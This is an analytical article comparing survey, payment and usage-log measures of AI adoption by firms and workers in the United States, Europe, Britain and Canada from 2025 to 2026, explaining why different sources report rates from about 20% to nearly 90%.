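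Bick and colleagues compare the share of firms using AI in production in the United States and Europe, which both surveys measured in the first quarter of 2025. It was 7% in the United States and 4% in the EU, and only Sweden and Austria had higher rates than the United States. However, the two surveys' questions differ even here. The EU questionnaire gives examples of production use such as predictive maintenance, drones and assembly robots, which might lead a law firm or a hotel to answer no. The Census Bureau's old question didn't have this industrial slant, so the examples could explain part of the American lead. Comparing AI use for any purpose would seem to put European firms ahead, even though American workers use AI more, but the two rates for firms come from very different questions.

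Canada's 19.2% is almost identical to the BTOS result of 19.8% for the two weeks to 19 April 2026, but the match is largely coincidental because the Canadian question covers fewer kinds of use over a much longer period. Spring 2025 allows a fairer comparison, because the Census Bureau was still asking about use in producing goods or services. Canada's rate was then 12.2%, while the American rate was between 7% in the first quarter and about 10% in early October. Canada's longer reference period could explain much or all of the gap.

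Growth is easier to compare than levels, because a survey that keeps its question the same repeats most of its biases. The latest annual increase was 6.5 points in the EU, 7.0 in Canada and 8 or 9 in the ONS survey. The BTOS rate rose by 7.7 points between November 2025 and November 2026, despite the new "Super Intelligence" wording. These periods don't coincide, and the EU and American questions changed slightly. Still, four agencies with quite different methods found firms adopting AI at a similar pace. Only the UK government's survey showed a much larger increase, of 16 points. An unusual feature of the BTOS therefore probably doesn't explain why measured American adoption is growing by seven or eight points a year rather than, say, 20.

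### Firm size and sector

Firms in information industries had the highest AI adoption rates in every one of these surveys that reports rates by sector. In Britain, 58% of information and communication businesses used AI according to ONS, and 61% according to the government survey. In Canada, the figure was 42.3% for information and cultural industries, followed by 40.4% for finance and insurance. Construction was far behind in both countries, at 13% in Britain and 9.2% in Canada. Canadian adoption also differed by location, with 21.0% of urban businesses using AI compared with 9.9% of rural ones.

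Large firms' measured lead in AI use depends on the wording of the survey question. In Canada, 27.8% of businesses with 100 or more employees used AI, about 1.4 times the national rate. In the United States, firms with 250 or more employees now use AI at about 1.7 times the national rate, but the ratio was only about 1.2 under the old production wording. Canada's question about goods and services therefore probably understates its large firms' lead.

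Canada also shows signs of the J-shaped pattern that the Census researchers found. Its smallest businesses, with one to four employees, had a rate of 19.9%. They and the businesses with 100 or more employees were both above the national rate of 19.2%, so those in between must have averaged below it.

Many firms that have not adopted AI see it as irrelevant to them. In Canada, 40.0% of businesses said this, and Ingham reports 38% for Britain, citing an analysis by Dwelly, a lettings company that develops AI for property management. The British share was 51% a year earlier. Firms evidently revise this judgement quickly, so it is a poor guide to where adoption will stop.

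## How many workers say they use AI in their jobs?

In a firm survey, one person answers for the whole business. Workers who answer for themselves know whether they use AI, and they can report it even if their employer hasn't approved it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Gene Walinski, a Home Depot store associate who uses an AI assistant at work. A manager filling in a business survey at head office might not know this.

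In February and March 2026, 38% to 55% of American workers said they used AI, depending on the survey. Much of that range probably comes from differences in how the surveys defined use.

### The Real-Time Population Survey

The RPS has run since 2020, and its authors added questions about generative AI in August 2024. Their Equitable Growth working paper describes the method. About 5,000 people answer each quarterly wave online. They belong to a panel of roughly 15 million that Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, recruits over the internet, and they earn between $1.65 and $2.75 per completed survey.

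This panel is not a random sample of Americans, so Qualtrics targets its invitations to make respondents resemble the population in age, sex, race, education, marital status, household income and region. The researchers then weight the answers, as the Census Bureau does for the BTOS, to match the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of the labour force. Correcting for one characteristic can make another match less well, so they repeat the adjustments until all the characteristics match.

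Weighting can't correct for characteristics that the researchers leave out. To check for such problems, they compared the RPS with official figures that they had not used to select the sample, including hours, earnings, time with the current employer and working from home, and found a close match. They also compared ChatGPT use with two surveys from 2024, one of which sampled addresses at random and included people without internet access. This comparison is more relevant, because people who answer online surveys for money could have typical earnings and still be unusually comfortable with new software. The results were similar, but the comparison covered only one product at an early date.

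The questionnaire defines generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Workers then answer yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The question sets no minimum frequency, so someone who uses a chatbot once a month can answer yes.

### Other surveys of American workers

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of results from its workforce surveys, reports that 53% of employees said in August 2026 that they use AI at work at least a few times a year. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and surveys employees online. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that 23,717 employees took part in February 2026, when the rate first reached 50%. With that many respondents, sampling error is less than one percentage point.

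Pew uses a narrower definition. In February 2026 it asked 5,119 adults whether they ever used an AI chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. It then asked the users who had paid work whether they used chatbots "for tasks at work". Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found that 38% of the 3,038 working adults did. A designer who uses AI only to generate images might answer no to the first question and so not be asked the second.

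The highest of the early 2026 rates comes from a Census Bureau household survey that is separate from the BTOS. The Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that in March 2026 about 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. The Bureau described AI broadly, as computer systems doing things people associate with human intelligence, and gave examples including machine learning and voice recognition. The most common tasks were searching for information or technical help (37%), writing (32%), generating ideas (32%), interpreting or summarising information (31%) and administrative work (27%).

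A list of tasks raises the count partly because workers who say yes to any one task count as AI users. If the Bureau had asked only about searching for information, it would have found 37%; the other ten tasks added 18 points. Like Eurostat's list of technologies, the list also reminds people of uses they might otherwise forget.

But each extra item gives respondents another chance to make a mistake. If 1% of non-users wrongly ticked each task, independently of the others, about 10% of non-users would be counted as users. The item about searching is especially ambiguous because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Pew found that 60% of adults read these summaries, while 49% used chatbots. A worker who has never used a chatbot could reasonably tell the Census Bureau that they use AI to search for information.

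Much of the difference between the Census result and the RPS seems to come from occasional users. Of the workers the Bureau counted as AI users, 30% had not used AI in the previous week, so about 38% of all workers had. In the November 2025 RPS, 35% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week. The two surveys therefore give similar figures for regular AI use, despite their different definitions.

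NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, also found a rate of 55%, but several months earlier. It asked "How often do you use AI at your workplace?" in a nationally representative poll on 7–9 November 2025. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that 45% answered "never", down from 58% in April. The poll reached only 1,090 adults, many of whom would not have had a job. If about 650 were employed, the margin of error would be around four points, so NORC's figure is much less precise than Gallup's.

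| Survey | What counts as use | Who answered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | AI chatbots, for tasks at work | 3,038 working adults | 38% (February 2026) |
| RPS | Generative AI, for the respondent's job | Workers aged 18 to 64, from a panel that is not a random sample | 43.4% (February 2026) |
| Gallup | AI, at least a few times a year | 23,717 employees, from a randomly recruited panel | 50% (February 2026) |
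| Census household survey | AI, broadly defined, for any of 11 tasks | Workers in US households | 55% (March 2026) |
| NORC | AI at the workplace, at least occasionally | Part of a sample of 1,090 adults | 55% (November 2025) |

The first four rates rise as the definition of use widens. Sampling methods are unlikely to explain most of the range, because Pew and Gallup both recruit their panels at random and still differed by 12 points in the same month. The RPS rate falls between theirs, so its paid online panel doesn't seem to contain a very unusual share of AI users, though the rate could still be a few points too high. Pew's lower figure might reflect its narrower question, its inclusion of workers over 64, or a sample with fewer technology enthusiasts.

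### Growth since 2024

Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* puts the RPS rate at 33.3% in August 2024 and 31.0% that November. The rate then rose in every wave until May 2026. It increased by 9.7 points in the year to November 2025 and by 10.1 points in the year to May 2026.

| | RPS | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 35.1% | 40% |
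| August 2025 | 37.4% | 45% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 40.7% | 46% |
| February 2026 | 43.4% | 50% |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | 52% |
| August 2026 | 40.5% | 53% |

The latest RPS figure breaks the pattern, with work use almost five points lower in August 2026 than in May, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the survey's results. With about 3,500 workers in each wave, chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than two or three points between waves.

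Use at work probably did not fall that much. Gallup recorded a small rise over the same three months, and the share of firms using AI in the BTOS also kept growing. Use of generative AI for any purpose fell only from 62% to 60.8%. The tracker's August comparison with the personal computer also puts work adoption at about 44%, so the 40.5% figure may be based on a different definition, such as use in the last week. Until there is another survey wave, the best reading of the RPS is that between 40% and 45% of American workers use generative AI for their jobs.

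Gallup's series is smoother and starts earlier, at 21% in 2023. Its rate rose eight points in the year to August 2026, close to the annual increases of seven or eight points in most of the firm surveys.

### What workers may miss or misreport

People disagree about what AI is. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% of adults named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and 3% search engines. A worker who thinks of robots may not count the software that drafts their emails. The RPS reduces this problem by defining generative AI and naming products, but this leaves out older kinds of AI, such as the machine learning that a bank uses to detect fraud.

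AI built into ordinary software is harder to measure because the user may not notice it. Equitable Growth's paper gives the example of automatic writing suggestions and treats its estimates as a lower bound for this reason. That is right for all use, including use people don't notice. But the RPS could also overstate deliberate use if its online panel attracts people who like new technology.

Worker surveys have the clearest advantage in measuring unapproved use. Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that 52% of employees used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, while 47% said their organisation had integrated AI tools. At least 5% of employees must therefore have used AI without reporting that their employer had integrated it. The true share is probably higher, because some people at organisations with AI tools do not use them. But not all of this use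 breaks a rule, since one in five employees did not know whether their organisation had integrated AI.

Workers may still hide their AI use, even in an anonymous survey. Allen suggests that employees may have been reluctant to admit using AI soon after generative tools became popular, when companies were worried about security, and that people in firms may now feel pressure to report it. If so, part of the measured growth reflects a greater willingness to report AI use, though nobody has measured how much.

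### Occupations and industries

In the November 2025 RPS, 63% of workers in finance and 62% in professional, scientific and technical services used generative AI for their jobs. Allen finds that, among the large industries, use grew fastest in manufacturing, where it rose 14.5 percentage points in a year to roughly 40%. Bick and colleagues report that the rate in professional services had reached 69.5% by May 2026. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that Gallup's highest rate was in technology, where 76% of employees used AI in August 2025.

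Figures for smaller industries are much less reliable. Bick and colleagues show that the RPS rate in construction went from 42.8% to 51.4% and back to 43.5% in three successive quarters. Construction workers make up only a small part of each survey wave, so swings of this size are probably noise.

Even 43% looks high for construction, given that only about 10% of painters and paperhangers use generative AI. The industry's managers, estimators and office staff may use it a lot. But an online panel could also include too few of the site workers who are least likely to use AI, and matching the sample to the national mix of occupations would not fully correct for that within a single industry.

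Differences between occupations are even larger. Equitable Growth's paper combines the four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026 to get enough respondents in each occupation.

| Occupations with high use | Rate | Occupations with low use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 85.4% | Stockers and order fillers | 14.8% |
| Computer programmers | 81.2% | Janitors and building cleaners | 13.8% |
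| Public relations specialists | 80.4% | Fast food and counter workers | 11.3% |
| Personal financial advisers | 79.7% | Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10.4% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% |

The exact order means little, because an occupation needed only 20 respondents to qualify for the ranking. A rate of 80% among 20 people could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The broad pattern is more reliable, with use highest in jobs that mostly involve producing or analysing information and lowest in those that involve physical work or dealing with people face to face.

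Receptionists are a partial exception, since much of their work is clerical and researchers have predicted that AI could help with clerical tasks. The paper suggests that workers in such jobs may have limited technical skills, or may face privacy and compliance rules that stop them from using AI.

Generative AI use also varies among workers in the same occupation. The share who use it is above 20% in about four in five occupations, but above 70% in only about one in six. In 40% of occupations, the share is between 20% and 50%, so a substantial minority of workers use it.

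AI use also varied by education, as it did by occupation. In NORC's November poll, 74% of workers with a bachelor's degree said they used AI at work at least occasionally, compared with 38% of those with a high school education or less. The rate was 58% or 59% in every age group under 60, and 37% among workers 60 and older.

### The United States and Europe

American workers use AI more than European workers do. Brookings, which included the paper by Bick and colleagues in a March 2026 economics conference, gives the rates as 43% in the United States and 32% in Europe. The difference is clearer among workers than in the firm surveys, where differences in the questions make it hard to tell whether American or European firms use AI more.

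Bick and colleagues find that worker characteristics and the mix of firms account for an important share of the gap. A country with more graduates, or more jobs in finance and software, would have a higher rate even if people in identical jobs used AI equally everywhere. Management also seems to matter, since workers use AI more where firms actively encourage it. Gallup also finds that in US organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. Neither result proves that encouragement causes use, because managers have more reason to promote AI in teams whose work already suits it.

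## Why do surveys of the same economy report such different adoption rates?

Official surveys find AI in roughly a fifth to a third of firms, while central banks and consultancies report rates between 50% and 90%. Earlier surveys also disagreed. A review of 16 surveys by Leland Crane, Michael Green and Paul Soto, which Allen summarises, found work-related adoption rates of about 5% to 40% in mid-2024. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag reports estimates from 9% to 78% for businesses in 2025. People can therefore cite a serious survey to support either the view that AI has barely entered the economy or the view that it is nearly everywhere.

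### The surveys with the highest rates

The four-country executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues combines national panels that asked the same question between November 2025 and January 2026. The Atlanta Fed runs the American panel (the SBU), the Bank of England the British one, the Bundesbank the German one, and Macquarie University the Australian one. Executives ticked the AI technologies their business currently used from a list of seven options, including "other", and a firm counted as a user if its executive ticked at least one. The adoption rate was 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia.

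In the United States and Britain, recruiters telephone a company, confirm a person's position there and then invite them to join an unpaid online panel. About 70% of the American respondents and more than 90% of the British ones are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Yotzov and colleagues contrast this with paid internet surveys of executives, in which as many as 80% of respondents can be impostors.

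The survey's headline figure, that 69% of firms use AI, is a weighted average rather than a simple share of firms. The American, British and German rates are weighted by employment, while the Australian rate is not. The average then weights each country by its number of responses, so Germany, with about 2,500 firms, counts more than twice as much as the United States, with 1,032. Members of the same team sometimes leave out the employment weighting when they describe their results. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) states that 78% of US firms use AI. Applied to the country's roughly six million firms, that would mean 4.7 million firms using AI, whereas the BTOS rate at the time implied about 1.1 million.

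Each August since 2024, the New York Fed has asked businesses in New York and northern New Jersey whether they used AI as part of their business processes in the past six months. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers said yes in August 2026, up from 40% and 26% a year earlier. The economists did not count firms that used AI only to search for information, so their definition is stricter than most in that respect.

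McKinsey's survey has the highest rate, with nearly nine in ten respondents reporting regular AI use in at least one business function. According to Benaich, McKinsey collected answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and weighted them by each country's contribution to world GDP. Of the respondents, 36% worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, where a chatbot in one department is enough for a respondent to answer yes. The previous year's rate was already 88%, so the survey can no longer measure much growth.

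### How much does weighting explain?

To see how much of the gap between the BTOS and the SBU comes from weighting, we can combine Allen's figures for each size class's share of firms and employment with the average BTOS rates for the 12 weeks to early October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
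|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% | 21.9 | 6.1 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All | | | | about 23% | about 34% |

The same answers from the same firms therefore give either 23% or 34%. The second figure is probably too low, because it applies a single adoption rate to all firms with 250 or more employees, however large they are. The Census researchers could weight each firm separately, and for the winter of 2025–26 they got 32%, even though only about 30% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI. This is possible only if the largest of those firms used AI at a much higher rate than the others. The true employment-weighted rate in autumn 2026 may have been near 40%.

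Weighting firms by employment still can't raise the adoption rate to 78%. If every firm with 250 or more employees used AI and smaller firms kept their BTOS rates, the employment-weighted rate would be 68%. To reach 78%, about half of the workers at smaller firms would also have to be at firms that use AI, compared with about a quarter in the BTOS.

The SBU's unweighted results support the same conclusion. Counting each responding firm once gives an adoption rate of 69.4%. The sample has more large firms than the economy does (27.4% have at least 250 employees and 38.2% have fewer than 50), but applying the BTOS rates to this mix of sizes gives 31%. The two surveys would differ by almost 40 points even if they covered firms of the same sizes. Employment weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between the BTOS and SBU rates for late 2025, so these two surveys don't fit Allen's view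 that differences in samples and units of analysis are probably the main reason the surveys disagree.

The economist John Haltiwanger, who co-wrote the Census working paper, thinks that firm size and industry can reconcile the surveys. In an interview for the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), he says that the BTOS gives rates of 50% to 70% for a mix of firms similar to that in the Fed surveys. This would be close to the SBU's result and to the 58% in a survey of chief financial officers. But he says he got these rates by looking at larger firms in AI-intensive sectors, while Yotzov and colleagues show that the SBU's mix of industries closely matches the whole economy's. Haltiwanger's figures are good evidence that AI use is already the norm among large firms in finance, information and professional services, but they don't explain a national rate of 78%.

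### Wording and reference period

The SBU's list of technologies raises its count but doesn't explain the whole gap. Its adoption rate for large language models alone is 54%, which is 22 points above the employment-weighted BTOS rate for AI of any kind.

Britain provides a cleaner test because the ONS survey also uses a list of technologies. In June 2026, the ONS found an adoption rate of 49% among firms with 250 or more employees. About six months earlier, the Bank of England's panel had found an employment-weighted rate of 71%. Reweighting the ONS size classes could not give more than 49%, because no class had a higher rate. Unless the very largest British firms are far ahead of other large firms, most of the difference must come from who answers and what they count as use.

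The reference period also varies. The BTOS covers two weeks, the executive surveys cover current use, and the New York Fed's survey covers six months. Among workers in the November 2025 RPS, 40.7% used generative AI for their jobs and 35.2% had done so in the previous week, so a short window misses some occasional users.

The two-week window in the BTOS probably lowers its reported adoption rate among very small firms, which make up most of its sample, but hardly affects the rate among large ones. Suppose every worker has a 5% chance of using AI in any two-week period, independently of colleagues and of earlier periods. The chance that somebody at a firm with n workers uses it is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three workers and 99% for 100. Over 13 periods, or about six months, the three-person firm's chance rises to 86%, while the 100-person firm's rises only to nearly 100%. Real people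 use AI more regularly than this, so a longer window would add much less in practice.

### Who answers, and what they count

Yotzov and colleagues argue that most people who answer the BTOS are not executives and may not know whether their firm uses AI. Goldschlag notes that researchers disagree about whether executives are better informed. A chief executive will have heard about the company's AI contract but may not know whether anyone in the warehouse uses it.

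About a tenth of BTOS respondents say they don't know, which is too few to close the gap. Wrong "no" answers are a bigger concern, especially at large firms, where nobody sees all of the work. But at a firm with five employees, whoever fills in the form probably knows the answer in either survey.

Yet smaller firms also report far more AI use in the SBU than in the BTOS. Allen finds that the rate of LLM use in the SBU is similar in every size class below 250 employees. The survey's averages (46.4% unweighted and 54% employment-weighted) imply that this rate is about 40%. In the BTOS, less than a fifth of all firms were using AI of any kind at the time. Respondents' ignorance probably doesn't explain such a large difference at small firms.

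Respondents may also differ in how much use they think is enough to count. Allen suggests that people answering the BTOS may still think of fairly substantial use, since the Census Bureau originally designed the question to capture that. An executive ticking boxes on a list, by contrast, could count a single subscription. More than two-thirds of the executives use AI in a typical week, and some may have ticked a box only because they use a chatbot themselves.

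Surveys that let firms report degrees of AI use show how much the adoption rate depends on the threshold. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, which covers businesses in and around Arkansas and Missouri, 34% of firms said that a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly, and another 25% were testing them. Counting testing as adoption adds 25 points to the rate, more than the entire BTOS rate at the end of 2025. The range is even wider in a Bundesbank survey covered by EconoTimes' *German companies lag in large-scale AI use, BIS publication says*, where 7% of German companies used generative AI on a large scale, while 68% either used it or planned to by the end of the year.

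The reported rates may also depend on which firms agree to take part. Only about one in ten businesses answers the BTOS. The executive panels consist of people who agreed by telephone to fill in a central bank's questionnaire every month without pay. They may tend to work for better-managed firms with time to spare, and Yotzov and colleagues find that more productive firms are more likely to use AI.

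To show that their panels are representative, the researchers compare ten years of answers about sales and employment with official statistics, and the two move closely together. But they first rescaled the survey data to match the average and variance of the official series, so the comparison shows only that these firms' sales and employment rise and fall with the economy's. A panel of unusually modern companies could pass the same test. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap. With 1,032 responses, a simple random sample would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points around 78%, and even if weighting doubled that, it would still be far smaller than the gap.

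Allen also suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use because it makes them look efficient. This could raise the executive rates, but the same executives' other answers suggest that the effect is small. About nine in ten told the Atlanta Fed that AI had made no difference to productivity at their firm, when they could easily have claimed a gain.

### A consistency test

Worker surveys provide a check on firm surveys. If a firm counts as a user whenever at least one of its workers uses AI, then everyone who uses AI at work is employed by a firm that counts. The employment-weighted firm rate therefore can't be lower than the worker rate, and the two would be equal only if every employee of those firms used AI.

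In late 2025, 35.2% of workers in the RPS had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. Dividing that figure by each firm survey's rate gives the share of employees at AI-using firms who would have to be weekly users. The BTOS fails this test because its employment-weighted rate was 32%, which would require 110% of those employees to be weekly users.

| Employment-weighted firm rate, late 2025 | Rate | Implied share of their employees using generative AI each week |
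|---|---|---|
| BTOS, AI in a business function | 32% | 110% |
| BTOS supplement, workers use AI for tasks | 41% | 86% |
| SBU, LLMs for text generation | 54% | 65% |
| SBU, any of seven technologies | 78% | 45% |

A share of 110% is impossible, and 86% is hard to believe because many employees of AI-using firms drive vans, stock shelves or look after patients. The SBU's implied shares are much more plausible. This suggests that many firms answer no on the BTOS even though some of their staff use AI.

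The RPS includes government employees and self-employed people without staff, whom the BTOS leaves out. If these groups make up a fifth of workers and half of them use AI each week, the weekly rate among everyone else would be 31.5%, just below the BTOS's 32%. The two surveys would then be consistent only if 98% of the employees at AI-using firms used AI each week. The RPS estimate could also be too high, because its online panel is not a random sample. But even a true weekly rate of 25% would require 78% of those employees to use AI each week.

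The result is less damaging to the BTOS than it may seem, because the survey's main question is about AI in the business's functions, and an employee who privately asks a chatbot to tidy up an email hasn't changed how any function works. In the Richmond Fed interview, Haltiwanger suggests firms know some of their workers use AI in this way but don't require it. He also says the gap between firms' formal use and their workers' use was smaller than the researchers had expected. But firms answered for both in the supplement, so their answer about workers' use still depends on what a manager knows. The 86% in the table implies that managers miss a good deal.

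There is a similar discrepancy between the New York Fed's survey of firms and what workers report. Among firms that use AI, the median share of workers using it was 17% in services and 7% in manufacturing, according to Liberty Street Economics, while more than 40% of American workers say they use generative AI for their jobs. The medians count small and large firms equally, so a minority of firms with very high use could raise the average among workers well above them. But many managers probably also underestimate how many of their staff use AI.

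### The transatlantic puzzle

European data once seemed to explain the low BTOS rate. On average across European countries, firms are five times as likely to use AI for any purpose as to use it in production. The St. Louis Fed applied this ratio to the 7% of American firms that reported production use in early 2025, and predicted that 34% would report using AI if asked about any purpose.

When the Census Bureau broadened its question, it found 17%. By then production use had risen to 10%, and the same method predicts 45.4% from that figure, so the shortfall is larger than it first appears.

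To explain the difference, the economists put more weight on the European questionnaire's list of technologies than on its exclusion of firms with fewer than ten employees. Leaving such firms out of the BTOS makes little difference, whereas the two BTOS supplements, which had longer lists of technologies or business functions, found higher rates than the main question did. If the list explains the difference, the BTOS misses at least half of what a European statistician would call adoption.

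But the prediction also assumes that "production" means the same thing in both surveys, which is doubtful. The old BTOS rate of 10% was 58% of the new rate of about 17%, so if respondents had taken the old question literally, more than half of the firms using AI would have been using it in production. Yet production was among the least common functions in the supplement, so many American firms must have interpreted "producing goods or services" broadly. A law firm that drafted contracts with AI, for example, might have answered yes. The European question gives industrial examples, which encourage a narrower interpretation.

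This would make the European ratio too high to apply to American data. If 8% of EU firms, instead of 4%, would have said yes to the American production question, and 20% use AI for any purpose, the ratio would be 2.5 instead of 5. The predicted American rate would then fall to 17.5% using the production rate from early 2025, and to 25% using October's. In that case, the different meanings of "production" would explain most of the puzzle, and the European list of technologies might explain the rest. Giving both questionnaires to the same firms would show whether this explanation is right.

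The St. Louis Fed concludes that the apparent gap between worker and firm adoption in the United States came mostly from the wording of the old question. But weighting firms by their number of employees closes more of the gap than the new wording did. The new wording raised the firm rate by about seven points, and weighting raises it by another 14.

### Which figure answers which question?

Allen recommends the BTOS for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, the RPS for the share of workers who use generative AI, and the SBU as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work. The first two recommendations are sound as long as "adopted" means use that the business recognises as its own. Whether the SBU's 78% is an upper bound depends on what "access" means. If one user is enough to make a firm count, nearly every large employer would qualify, and the true figure could be higher than 78%.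 If access means that an employer provides a tool, 78% is probably too high, because it includes firms whose only AI is a robot or an image-processing system.

| Question | Best figure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How many US businesses use AI in their operations? | BTOS, 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) | Mostly reflects small firms, and misses much informal use |
| How many Americans work for such businesses? | BTOS supplement, 32% (winter 2025–26) | A year old, with the same undercount |
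| How many Americans work for firms with any AI at all? | SBU, 78% (November 2025) | Volunteer panel and a broad list of technologies |
| How many US workers use generative AI in their jobs? | RPS, 40% to 45% (2026) | Includes people who rarely use it |
| Is AI in regular use somewhere in most large organisations worldwide? | McKinsey, nearly nine in ten (mid-2026) | Not a count of firms |

The BTOS series that began in November 2025 is the best American source on how fast AI is spreading among firms. It rose by 7.7 percentage points in a year, while the New York Fed's rate for service firms rose by 21 and McKinsey's hardly changed. These results could all come from the same process. If a survey counts any regular use at a large company, its adoption rate approaches 100% early and then levels off, whereas the rate starts rising later if the survey asks small firms about the last two weeks.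 The annual gain therefore depends partly on how strictly a survey defines adoption. A forecaster who takes the New York Fed's figure as the national pace would expect adoption to be complete within about two years.

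## What do payment records and logs of AI conversations add?

Surveys rely on people to describe AI use accurately, and many managers apparently can't. Payment records and usage logs avoid this problem because companies create them automatically whenever somebody buys or uses a product. But each source covers only one company's customers.

### Payments through Ramp

Ramp sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, and its AI index covers more than 85,000 American businesses that use them. Ramp (2026) counts a business as an adopter in a given month if it paid anything for an AI product or service. Software identifies these payments from merchants' names and the individual lines on receipts and bills. By this definition, 55.9% of the businesses were adopters in September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier. Ramp has since put the October rate at 56.8%.

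Ramp thinks its index probably underestimates adoption because it misses free tools and personal accounts that employees use for work. FRED Blog points out that the index also misses AI features built into other software. With its December 2025 figures, Ramp warned that it was probably undercounting businesses that get Google's Gemini free with their Workspace plans.

Despite these omissions, Ramp's rate is more than twice the 25% in the BTOS. Neither the mix of firm sizes nor the mix of industries can explain this gap. Ramp's rate was 50.0% even among small businesses, and its lowest rate in the seven sectors it lists was 33.0%, in accommodation and food. In retail, Ramp's rate was 49.9%, compared with about 14% in the BTOS last spring.

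The BTOS may miss some paid use, but much of the gap probably comes from the kind of business that chooses Ramp. A restaurant that manages its spending with software is likely to be more open to other new software than one that keeps paper receipts. Ramp also serves start-ups, and its *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) gives an adoption rate of 80% for businesses backed by venture capital. If Ramp signed up more of these businesses, its index would rise even if no firm changed its behaviour.

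A firm counts as an adopter if it pays for a single AI subscription, and the median paying firm spent only $15.70 per employee on AI in September. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) announced a shift of focus from adoption to spending because the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". That was premature, because even Ramp's customers would not all be paying for AI until 2030 if the share rose by 12.1 percentage points a year.

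Spending is also an imperfect measure of AI use, because prices change quickly. AI companies charge business customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that the effective price of a million tokens had fallen 41% from its March peak, to $0.68. Between late September and late October, the businesses whose tokens Ramp tracks used 37.1% more tokens but spent 8.9% more on them. When prices fall like this, both spending and AI companies' revenue understate the growth in use.

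Ramp's figures for individual providers also show that one AI company's logs give an incomplete picture of how businesses use AI. In September, 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 55.9% paid for any AI. At least 28.5% of businesses, or about half of all adopters, must therefore have paid both, and neither company's logs would cover all of their AI use. Anthropic's share was 16.7% in December 2025, so most of its business customers on Ramp in September were new. Ramp changed its methods in June, which may account for some of the increase.

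### How Anthropic turns conversations into statistics

The best-known usage index is the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's Claude models. Anthropic builds it in five steps.

1. It draws a sample. For its March 2026 edition, it sampled 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February. They came from Claude.ai, its chat product, and from its API, which lets customers' software call the model directly.
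2. It anonymises the transcripts and reports only totals for groups of conversations, so that nobody's individual conversation becomes public.
3. A model matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation.
4. A model also labels how the person worked with Claude, using five types of interaction.
5. Anthropic calculates each task's share of the total and uses O\*NET to link tasks to occupations.

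Two of the five interaction types count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, with little further discussion. In a "feedback loop", the user might ask for an edited email and then for a more casual version. The other three count as augmentation: the user develops a piece of work with Claude, has Claude check their work, or asks for an explanation.

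These labels describe the conversation, which may be only a small part of the work. A translator might paste in a document, ask Claude to translate it, and then spend three hours correcting the result in another program. Anthropic would count the conversation as automation, although the translator did most of the work.

### Anthropic's 2026 editions

The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) uses data from November 2025, and the March edition (Anthropic, 2026) uses data from February 2026. Chat use became more varied between those two months, but API use did not.

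| | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks, share of Claude.ai use | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| Ten most common tasks, share of API use | 28% | 32% | 33% |

The logs give little evidence that workers were finding more uses for Claude's chat product. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because some students were on holiday. If work makes up the remainder, its share stayed at 46%. Almost all of the tasks in the February sample had also appeared in earlier ones.

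Programmers were also moving from chat to Claude Code, a software-writing agent whose activity appears in the API data. Claude Code splits a job into many smaller calls to the model, and Anthropic labels these as separate tasks, so the API figures can look more varied than the underlying work. Without this splitting, the ten most common tasks might have made up well over a third of API use.

Businesses that use Claude through software hand over more of the work than people who chat with it. In the September 2025 edition of its report, Anthropic classified 77% of business API use as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. This makes sense because a program that sorts invoices runs without a person there to discuss each one.

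The trend in automation is much less clear. Directive conversations rose from 27% of Claude.ai use in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November, when 52% of conversations were augmentation and 45% were automation. Anthropic suggests that new features such as file creation and memory may have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. The share of automation in the API data fell sharply by February. Someone extrapolating from the August figures would have expected automation to keep rising.

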